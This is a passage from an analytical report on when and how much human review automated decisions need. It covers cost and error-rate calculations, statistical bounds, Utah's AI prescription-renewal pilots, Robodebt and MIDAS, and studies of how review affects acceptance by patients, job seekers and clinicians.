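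Mitchell and colleagues agree that reviewers often fail, but put much of the blame on systems designed without considering what reviewers need. They want developers to build in pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to train reviewers and preserve their skills. If that works, Green's evidence shows the failings of badly designed oversight more than the limits of what oversight could achieve. For now this is mostly a hope, since much of the support for their remedies comes from research on older kinds of automation.

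Gaudeul and colleagues take a position closer to Green's. They recommend replacing reliance on individual reviewers with an oversight system that monitors outcomes, checks overrides for bias and sets out when staff should intervene. Their experiment also shows why testing the software alone is not enough. The fair model met the relevant criterion by ignoring gender and nationality, but the people using it still favoured applicants of their preferred nationality.

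Green's argument is most convincing when a government adopts a system with no evidence that anyone can correct its errors, and weaker when an agency has measured its reviewers and found that they remove more errors than they add. His second stage is also harder to apply outside government. Voters have a claim to approve how a welfare office decides who gets benefits, but an insurer or a bank has no comparable public to ask, so a regulator would have to judge the evidence instead.

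## Deciding how many cases to review and when to review fewer

An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions a day and spends six minutes reviewing each one needs 1,000 hours of review a day. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on cases reviews 70, so the insurer needs about 143 reviewers each day. If it makes decisions on 260 days a year and each reviewer works 220 days, it has to employ about 169. At an assumed $60 an hour, the reviews cost $60,000 a day.

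If the insurer hires only 50 reviewers, they can either review 3,500 cases properly, at six minutes each, or go through all 10,000 at about two minutes each. Going through all of them lets the insurer keep telling regulators that a person checks every decision, but this is how review can turn into rubber-stamping because of a budget, without anyone choosing it. The insurer would do better to work out which cases need the full six minutes.

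### What one review is worth

A review is worth doing if the expected loss it prevents, minus the expected loss from wrong overrides, is greater than its cost. With *e* for the chance that the output is wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *w* for the wrong override rate, the condition is:

*edL* − (1 − *e*)*wM* > *c*

Here *L* is the loss when a wrong output goes uncorrected, *M* is the loss when a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the review.

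Suppose either kind of mistake on an insurance claim costs $500 and a six-minute review costs $6. If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, and reviewers catch 65 percent of errors and wrongly change 1 percent of correct outputs, each review prevents $16.25 of expected loss and causes $4.75. The net gain of $11.50 is nearly twice the cost of the review. If the software's error rate falls to 1 percent, each review adds $1.70 of expected loss, so the insurer should not review these claims even if review were free. Review is worth its cost only when the software's error rate is above 3.3 percent.

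Higher stakes lower the break-even rate less than one might expect. If both kinds of mistake cost $20,000, the rate is still about 1.6 percent, because wrong overrides cost as much as the errors that reviewers catch. The rate is much lower when a wrongful refusal costs far more than a wrongful reversal. If a wrongful refusal costs a patient $20,000, while wrongly reversing a refusal costs the insurer a $500 payment it did not owe, review is worth its cost whenever more than about one refusal in 1,200 is wrong. This is a good economic reason for state laws that require a clinician for refusals and leave approvals to the software.

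The chance of error also varies from case to case, so a deployer with too few reviewers should send them the cases where review would help most. Twenty reviewers can handle 1,400 of the 10,000 daily cases. If 500 outputs are wrong and the reviewers take cases at random, they will see about 70 errors and correct about 45. If a risk score picks out 1,400 cases that contain 300 of the errors, the same reviewers will correct 195. They should still spend some of their time on a random sample of the other cases, because otherwise nobody would find out if the score stopped working.

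*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets a threshold for review based on the reviewer's time. It takes κ minutes on average to find an existing mistake, *R* minutes to repair it, and *c* minutes to deal with the consequences if it goes uncaught. Checking saves time only if the error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With 5 minutes to find a mistake, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with the consequences, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. The model leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly override correct outputs, so its threshold keeps falling as the stakes rise, and it is too favourable to review where such overrides are common.

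Lijo finds that underestimating an automated system's error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. In this example, when errors are common, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on each task, but everyone together loses 33.5 minutes once later corrections are counted. If she overestimates the rate tenfold, only 7 minutes are lost. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI model checked figures in business briefs. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. People may react less sharply, but managers who praise a system's accuracy to its reviewers risk making them check too little.

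### What a clean record proves

All these calculations need the error rate, which deployers usually estimate from the reviews themselves. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When reviewers find no errors, the largest error rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For small rates, it is very close to 3/*n*.

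A clean record of 250 cases therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 percent. To get the bound down to 0.1 percent, a deployer needs about 3,000 clean cases. A few errors do not make a record worthless, but they loosen the bound considerably:

| Errors found | Bound after 250 cases | After 1,250 cases | After 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% | 0.16% |
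| 3 | 3.1% | 0.62% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.84% | 0.35% |

The table assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they detect only 65 percent of errors, the deployer has to divide the bound by 0.65, which raises it to about 1.8 percent for 250 clean cases. At a detection rate of 55 percent, the bound is nearly 2.2 percent. A deployer that has never run a seeded-error test does not know its reviewers' detection rate, so it cannot make this correction.

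An organization can decide when to stop reviewing every case by comparing the bound with the break-even rate. For the $500 claims, review is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 3.3 percent. If reviewers catch 65 percent of errors, about 140 reviewed cases with no errors found are enough to stop. The refusals that could cost a patient $20,000 require about 5,500 such cases. An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions a day can review that many quickly, although it may have to wait months for appeals to reveal some of the mistakes. A small clinic may never reach that number and should expect to keep reviewing every case.

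The deployer should check the assumptions that cases are independent and that future cases will resemble past ones. Ten requests from one patient give the deployer less information than one request from each of ten patients. A record from one version of the software, or from one kind of patient, is weak evidence about another.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a step-down of this kind with an AI system, run by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

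A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up her prescription in Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs and is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

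The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
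3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in all, although some early reports described it as 250 for each class of drug. The difference is large because the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. A total of 250 patients is little more than one for each of about 190 drugs. If ten of the patients take a blood thinner and the software makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent.

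Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires a review of all 1,000 patients. A clean sample of 100 cases would give a bound of 3 percent, while a clean review of all 1,000 would give 0.3 percent.

The agreement lists benchmarks for the first phase, such as the share of requests the software approves and how often physicians agree with it, but does not set a pass mark for either. The company and the state can therefore see the results before deciding whether they are good enough.

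#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the program to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a physician may need to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

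The state refused a day later, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said the program was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. Officials added that Doctronic reported every month and had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving past that phase, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to review the data with them and have since formed a joint working group with the board.

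Full review helped Doctronic by giving the state an immediate answer to 11 of the board's 14 members and keeping the pilot running. But the objection it answered was about the first phase, which the agreement is meant to move beyond. The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on that change in June, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It warned that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself establish their safety.

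#### What the first results show

The state published results for the first five months in May. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the remaining 9 percent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these disputed cases, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all recommended renewals. Physicians thought the software was right to pass on 69 percent of the cases it sent them and overly cautious in the other 31 percent.

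The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The second physician might have questioned some of the other 91 percent as well. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. Testing that properly would require two physicians to read the same undisputed cases without knowing what the software or the other physician had decided.

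The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient does not mention that she has developed kidney disease, the software and the physician may both miss it and approve the renewal. The detection rate for such mistakes could be close to zero.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, without requiring either. The office accepts that a full medical record can contain laboratory trends, new diagnoses and hospital notes that a record of dispensed drugs lacks, and that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But by one estimate 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people who most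 need another way to renew prescriptions. The office also points out that ordinary clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual checking.

That comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and nobody has measured the error rate of the clinics' queues either. The office also cites the physician's review in the first phase as a protection, but this is less convincing because that physician may lack the same records and will stop reviewing renewals in advance once the phase ends.

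#### Applying the bound

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and no later phase has been reported. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing and could be extended once, by up to a year. By December 2026, the pilot had therefore either ended or was running on an extension.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages. Suppose there were 250 requests, one from each patient the first phase allows for. The software would have recommended about 180 renewals, and in about five of them neither physician would have found the renewal appropriate. If those five were errors and the reviewers missed nothing, the true error rate could be nearly 6 percent. If all five were harmless requests for more information, the reviewers found no errors, but 180 renewals would still give an upper bound on the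 error rate of only 1.7 percent, or about 2.5 percent if reviewers catch 65 percent of errors. With fewer cases, the bounds would be higher.

So even a perfect first phase cannot show that fewer than one renewal in a hundred is wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had classed the disagreements it analysed as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring about typical cases, but a few hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare, serious mistake.

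According to the same page, the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. This order is awkward because reviewing fewer cases is meant to get patients their medicine sooner and give physicians more time, and the state may have to decide on the second phase before it knows how large those gains are.

The workload would fall. Physicians now see every request. In the third phase, at the rates reported in May, they would see 280 of every 1,000 because the software passes those on, plus between 36 and 72 of the others. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which could cut the workload further. The software would then approve kinds of cases that it used to pass on to physicians, and its earlier record of approvals would not cover them. In TechTarget's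 article, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello raises a related worry about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. She also considers most of the drugs in the pilot low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

#### The newer pilots

Utah has already extended the approach. It allows Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, to use AI to renew prescriptions for stable patients, such as those taking common drugs for anxiety or depression. *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes three phases of review, covering 250 requests in advance, then 1,000 afterwards, then monthly random samples.

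Legion's thresholds are the same numbers as Doctronic's, but they count requests rather than patients. A patient who renews several times could therefore account for several of Legion's 250 requests. The state kept the same numbers even though the drugs and their risks are different, which suggests that it did not derive them from an error rate it was willing to accept.

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's system to write a patient's first prescription for acne treatment, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for 12 months from the day Nolla offers the service to customers. Doctronic's 12 months began at signing, more than two months before its launch, so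 Nolla has more time to collect cases. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, by August AI, and the state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 further proposals.

A randomised comparison would give Utah better evidence than agreement rates. The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI compared using an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram with the usual practice of two readers. Utah could likewise randomly assign patients to have their renewals reviewed beforehand or afterwards, and count how many in each group stop taking their medicine or end up in hospital.

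### Robodebt and MIDAS

Two governments cut human checking without first collecting evidence of this kind. Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015 the government removed most of that work and left recipients to explain the difference. If they did not, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

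The average is often wrong for welfare claimants, because many work for only part of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income. After the agency removed staff from the process, it went from about 20,000 such cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on such averages alone was unlawful. In 2020 it ended the scheme and promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. People affected later received compensation through class actions, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

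Michigan's MIDAS began automatically accusing claimants of fraud in October 2013. It sent them questionnaires through online accounts that many no longer checked, and treated failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Penalties could be four times the disputed benefit. Michigan stopped fully automated findings in 2015, later refunded about $21 million, and agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022.

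Because 93 percent of the automated accusations were wrong, a very small review would have revealed the problem. Even if reviewers had caught only 65 percent of errors, their chance of finding none in ten files would have been about one in 10,000. At an hour per file, the review would have taken one state employee a day and a half.

But the reviewers would have needed the right information. An Australian official who only repeated the calculation would have got the same average and confirmed the debt. She would have needed payslips to find the mistake, and staff could obtain those under the earlier process.

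Both schemes relied on affected people to object, which is a poor way to detect errors when people do not receive the letter, do not understand it or cannot find old records. A low number of appeals would have made the schemes look accurate. Officials would also have seen the savings at once, while the losses fell on claimants and reached the budget only years later, as refunds. They counted *c* in the review rule but left out *L*.

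### When to bring reviewers back

Before reducing review, a deployer needs to decide what would make it increase review again. If it waits until something goes wrong, the managers who promised the savings will judge whether the problem is serious.

Some triggers apply to individual cases. Legion's system must send a patient to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Utah's policy memorandum proposed similar rules for Doctronic's riskier drugs. A patient who takes a blood thinner and reports unusual bruising or planned surgery would go to a physician. Patients on blood thinners would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have their treatment reviewed by physicians twice a year after that, however well the software's renewals had gone. The memorandum proposed no trigger for the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and recommended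 taking it off the list. The state later reported that it had removed one drug.

Other triggers apply to the whole system, and a large enough sample can supply them. Suppose a deployer accepts an error rate of 1 percent and checks 300 random cases a month. It could return to full review whenever the checkers find seven or more errors in a month. They would find that many by chance in about 3 percent of months if the error rate were still 1 percent, and in roughly four months out of five if it had risen to 3 percent.

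Reviewers take much longer to detect problems with smaller samples. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5 percent sample is 50 cases. If 2 percent of renewals are wrong and reviewers catch 65 percent of the errors they see, they will find none in about half of the months, even though about 20 wrong renewals go out each month. A percentage is therefore a poor way to set the sample size. The deployer should decide how large an increase in errors it wants to detect and calculate the number of cases from that.

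Several other events should bring back full review without waiting for the sample:

- a confirmed error that caused serious harm, or could have
- a new version of the software, or a change to the threshold at which it passes cases on
- a new drug, product or group of people, for which review can return for the new cases alone
- a sudden change in how many cases the software approves
- a rise in complaints or successful appeals
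- a fall in the reviewers' own detection rate

Restoring review requires enough reviewers. An insurer that has cut its reviewers from 143 to 20 can examine 1,400 cases a day, so 8,600 decisions will be left waiting on the first day of restored review. It could keep former reviewers on call and have them review some cases every month to stay in practice. It could also restore review only for refusals and let approvals continue without it. Otherwise it has to hold decisions back, and it should work out in advance how long an affected person can safely wait. A claim for a blood test can wait a week, but that would be too long for a patient who is about to run out of heart medicine. The plan for her might be a short emergency supply from the pharmacist, which Utah law already allows for many drugs, until a physician has looked at her case.

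## How review affects acceptance by professionals and the public

A deployer needs professionals to work with the system and affected people to accept its decisions, but reviewing every case does not guarantee either. Utah's medical board opposed the prescription pilot while physicians were still checking every renewal.

The claim that human review builds trust can refer to three outcomes. *Stated trust* is the trust people report when asked. *Actual use* is whether they rely on the system, for example by accepting its recommendation or applying to an employer that uses it. *Well-placed trust* is following the system when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts 90 percent of a program's correct suggestions and 90 percent of its wrong ones uses it heavily, but her trust is badly placed.

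Different measures of acceptance can give different results. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both about equally often. A tool can also be widely used without improving accuracy. Computer-aided detection, an early kind of software for reading mammograms, spread in the United States after the public insurer Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Large studies found no gain in diagnostic accuracy, as Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026) recount in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*.

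### Reluctance to use algorithms

Much of the research on acceptance goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. The reluctance came from seeing the mistakes, since people who had not seen the algorithm's results were indifferent to its advice or preferred it.

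In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) looked for a remedy by letting some people modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts before submitting them. These people were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm over their own forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. According to the abstract, this held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. Advocates of human review often draw on this finding because it suggests that a little control is enough for people to accept an algorithm.

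A recent replication supports the finding that people are more likely to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, and told them that a model was off by 80 bikes on average. One group had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, and 51.1 percent chose the model. In a group that could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose it.

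Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information. The charts made little difference. Of the participants who saw them, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from transparency, but it provides little evidence that explanations alone persuade people to use a model.

Other recent evidence suggests that the original reluctance was never universal. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer experiments. The average aversion was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21). The paper describes it as dependent on context, quickly changing and often a result of how researchers study it. A deployer should therefore find out whether its own users are reluctant before it pays for reviewers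 to reassure them.

### More uptake and less accuracy

The experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) best shows the drawback of this reassurance. Sele and Chugunova recruited 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and career plans, and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction.

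Each participant made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles. Any preference for one source therefore had to come from its label.

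The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to a *delegation* group, in which the recommendation automatically became the prediction. The other 184 were in a *human-in-the-loop* group and could change the recommendation as much as they liked. In 40 percent of cases, the researchers gave participants in the second group the source they had not chosen, to test whether people were better at correcting a source they preferred, and found that they were not. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their predictions were right.

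Even in the delegation group, participants chose the model over the person 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points, but the average error also rose from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0, a loss of accuracy of about 3 percent. Both differences were statistically significant but modest.

Participants changed the largest errors less often than the smaller ones, and by less, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers as a safeguard. Sele and Chugunova counted the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants changed 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the others. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the smaller ones by 11.3.

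The experiment only partly explains why participants corrected large errors less than small ones. Participants were less likely to change very high or very low recommendations, whatever their accuracy. They also had the same nine facts as the model and no feedback, so they had no obvious way to tell a bad recommendation from a good one. A large error means that a student did much better or worse than the recommendation, and if those facts misled the model, they probably misled the participant too. This would explain why participants did not correct large errors more than small ones, but it remains unclear why they corrected them less.

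Participants who could adjust the recommendations made worse predictions than the delegation group but were not aware of it. They rated their confidence in their own predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the delegation group. Being able to adjust the recommendations therefore increased use and confidence but made trust slightly less justified.

Bohlen and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy. In their experiment, the average error was 128 bikes among people who could not change the model's predictions, 110 among those who could shift them by 50, and 100 among those who could change them freely. The two results are compatible because the participants had different alternatives. In the bicycle experiment, people who rejected the model had to guess alone, and most guessed less accurately than the model, so anything that persuaded them to use it helped. Sele and Chugunova's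 participants always got a recommendation, so adjusting it could help only if they knew better.

By the same reasoning, letting a hospital's doctors overrule a good program may improve care if they would otherwise ignore it, even if many of their changes are mistakes. If they would use the program anyway, those mistakes have no offsetting benefit. The Swiss experiment is a poor guide to experts who have information the model lacks, because they could do better than students working from the same profile as the model.

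### What job applicants want from a hiring system

The people in these experiments used the algorithm themselves, but people judged by one may care about other things. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, to measure how much each feature affected a system's chance of being preferred.

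| Change to the hiring system | Added chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
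| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued human involvement about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. The results do not support the idea that they wanted humans because humans catch mistakes. If applicants valued an appeal mainly as a way to overturn wrongful rejections, it should have been worth more to them when the system wrongly rejected 30 percent of qualified people than when it wrongly rejected 10 percent, but its value barely changed. The value they placed on a human decision did not rise with the error rate either, and it was slightly lower at the highest rate.

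Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value these procedures partly for their own sake, as signs of respect. Alternatively, applicants may doubt that appeals work at an employer whose system is often wrong, or take the offer of an appeal as a hint that the true error rate is higher than stated.

The job seekers also did not seem to think much about which mistakes the human could find. A human reviewer never sees the applicants rejected by an initial AI screening, but can see everyone if the AI only makes suggestions. The job seekers preferred AI that only makes suggestions by just 3 points, and this gap did not widen as wrongful rejections became more common. Much of the benefit to an employer's reputation may therefore come from announcing that a human decides, whether or not that human could reverse a wrongful rejection.

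The choices were hypothetical and the features had no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Stated attitudes also predict behaviour imperfectly. On a five-point scale, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they need work. A steady flow of applications therefore does not show that applicants trust AI hiring.

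### Borrowers and the acceptance of refusals

Experiments with borrowers are less favourable to human oversight. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which 267 people judged a fictional loan approval system that varied in its explanations, human oversight and opportunities to contest the result. According to Wang and colleagues, participants valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision, but adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair they thought the system was.

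Job seekers and borrowers may respond differently, but the wording probably matters too. Participants in the hiring experiment were told that a human *decides*, while those in the loan experiment were told that a human *supervises*. People may reasonably place little value on a supervisor who might never look at their case. Lenders that say their staff "oversee" an automated system may therefore gain little goodwill.

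Another study that Wang and colleagues cite found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Older psychological research helps explain why a refusal can be easier to accept after a hearing. In a 1977 experiment, giving people a say reduced their sense of injustice even when the outcome did not improve. Later work found that a say raised perceived fairness even when it came too late to change the decision. This effect is useful to an honest deployer, but it also means that a hearing that cannot change the decision can calm people who have a good case.

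### What patients trust

Medical experiments show that patients care about how a doctor uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine being patients in four eye consultations. For some, the doctor worked without AI. For others, software highlighted features in pictures of the retina, or went further and suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor then reviewed.

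In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.62 and 5.42, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 570 people, repeated these results and also varied when the doctor saw the software's suggestion. When the doctor examined the patient's information first, suggesting a diagnosis no longer reduced trust in the decision.

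Patients trust a doctor more when she forms her own judgment before seeing the AI's. Their confidence may be too high, because trainee radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing the AI's assessment still changed some ratings out of deference to it.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes two more experiments in which AI lowered acceptance. Among 1,762 American adults, trust in a physician and the intention to seek care both fell when the description mentioned AI assistance. In an older study, 40 percent of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human, but only 26 percent signed up for one by a computer, even though the computer was equally accurate. The sign-up figures are valuable because they record behavior rather than stated intentions.

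Support for human review is even stronger in surveys. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), a survey of Australian consumers, 88 percent agreed that they "would be more comfortable if my doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries" before sharing them. But the statement did not mention a longer wait or a higher price, and few people would object to an extra check without either. A deployer would learn more by asking whether respondents would wait three days for the doctor's review.

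*Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports on focus groups that considered a choice a little closer to a real one. All but three participants said that if doctors suspected a serious neurological disease, they would choose a radiology practice that used AI, provided that radiologists kept responsibility for the final diagnosis. Here, human review may help a practice introduce AI by removing an objection that would otherwise send patients elsewhere. The finding does not easily apply to welfare claimants, who cannot take their case to another agency.

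### Professionals who have to sign

Doctors have adopted AI quickly, at least for paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question on current use, 72 percent used at least one kind of AI in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Only 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, where a doctor would have to judge a recommendation about a patient.

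Liability is a major reason physicians hesitate to adopt AI. Those surveyed ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability ranked highest on average, and 31 percent put them first. Coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance was also among the leading conditions for adopting a tool.

Fear of blame appears in other professions too. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports interviews with decision-makers in several fields, one of whom described adopting AI as "at your own peril". Judges may worry that a wrong decision made with an AI tool will become a political liability if they later run for office. Participants also named poor fit with existing work as a barrier, and in jobs where burnout is common, any extra effort can be enough to stop adoption. A sign-off requirement can add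 to both the workload and the fear of blame because it gives professionals another task and puts their names on the result.

Yet professionals want to keep final approval of automated decisions. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, mostly from one hospital system, about AI that prescribes without a clinician approving each decision. No more than about 5 percent supported it for new prescriptions. Support was highest, at 23.5 percent, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is close to what Utah's pilot covers.

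Most respondents wanted the software to stop and pass a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. When asked how much this feature affected their willingness to allow AI prescribing, 67.4 percent chose the strongest answer, which included the words "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it". Only 5.3 percent wanted AI companies to set the level.

Several clinicians objected that they would be blamed for mistakes they had not made. One wrote that if providers take on liability, "they should be compensated". Another wanted to see refill requests because they show a doctor when a patient is due for a follow-up visit. Removing the approval step can therefore disrupt work unrelated to checking the software.

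Clinicians can trust AI and still want human oversight. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82.1 percent trusted AI recommendations and 63.7 percent believed that AI would always need human oversight. The acute-care clinicians in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* also wanted to be able to override the tools they used.

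None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to a sign-off requirement, so they cannot show how much the requirement speeds or slows adoption. They do suggest that professionals accept AI more readily when they keep the final say, but less readily when keeping it means extra unpaid work and most of the blame. Employers can address both problems by counting review time as work and stating in advance who will pay for a mistake.

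### Fees and the support for review

Professionals may also have a financial reason to favour review. Fooken and colleagues model a group of doctors who earn a margin, θ, on each review, which is the fee minus the value of their time. Software with capability *q* saves them *B*(*q*) per case by helping with their work, but removes *x*(*q*) paid reviews per case by doing the work alone. Their gain per case is:

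*s*(*q*) = *B*(*q*) − θ*x*(*q*)

Software can assist doctors before it can work alone, because a doctor is there to catch its mistakes. Early improvements therefore save doctors time without costing them fees, but later ones cost more in fees than they save. Suppose a radiology practice earns a margin of $20 on each X-ray, and AI saves it $10 per X-ray, which it keeps. While the software only assists, the practice gains $10 per X-ray. If the software replaces 40 percent of the readings, the practice loses an average of $8 in margin per X-ray and is still $2 ahead. If the software replaces every reading, the practice is $10 worse off per X-ray and has reason to oppose it.

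If doctors can also influence how many reviews the rules require, the model predicts more reviews than patients would choose to pay for. The excess is θ/(λ*c*), where λ is the weight the policymaker gives to patients and *c* measures how quickly patients' losses grow as the number of reviews moves away from what is best for them. The extra fees make doctors more willing to accept the software, so required review widens adoption in the model. Patients fund this wider adoption by paying for extra reviews that cost more than they are worth.

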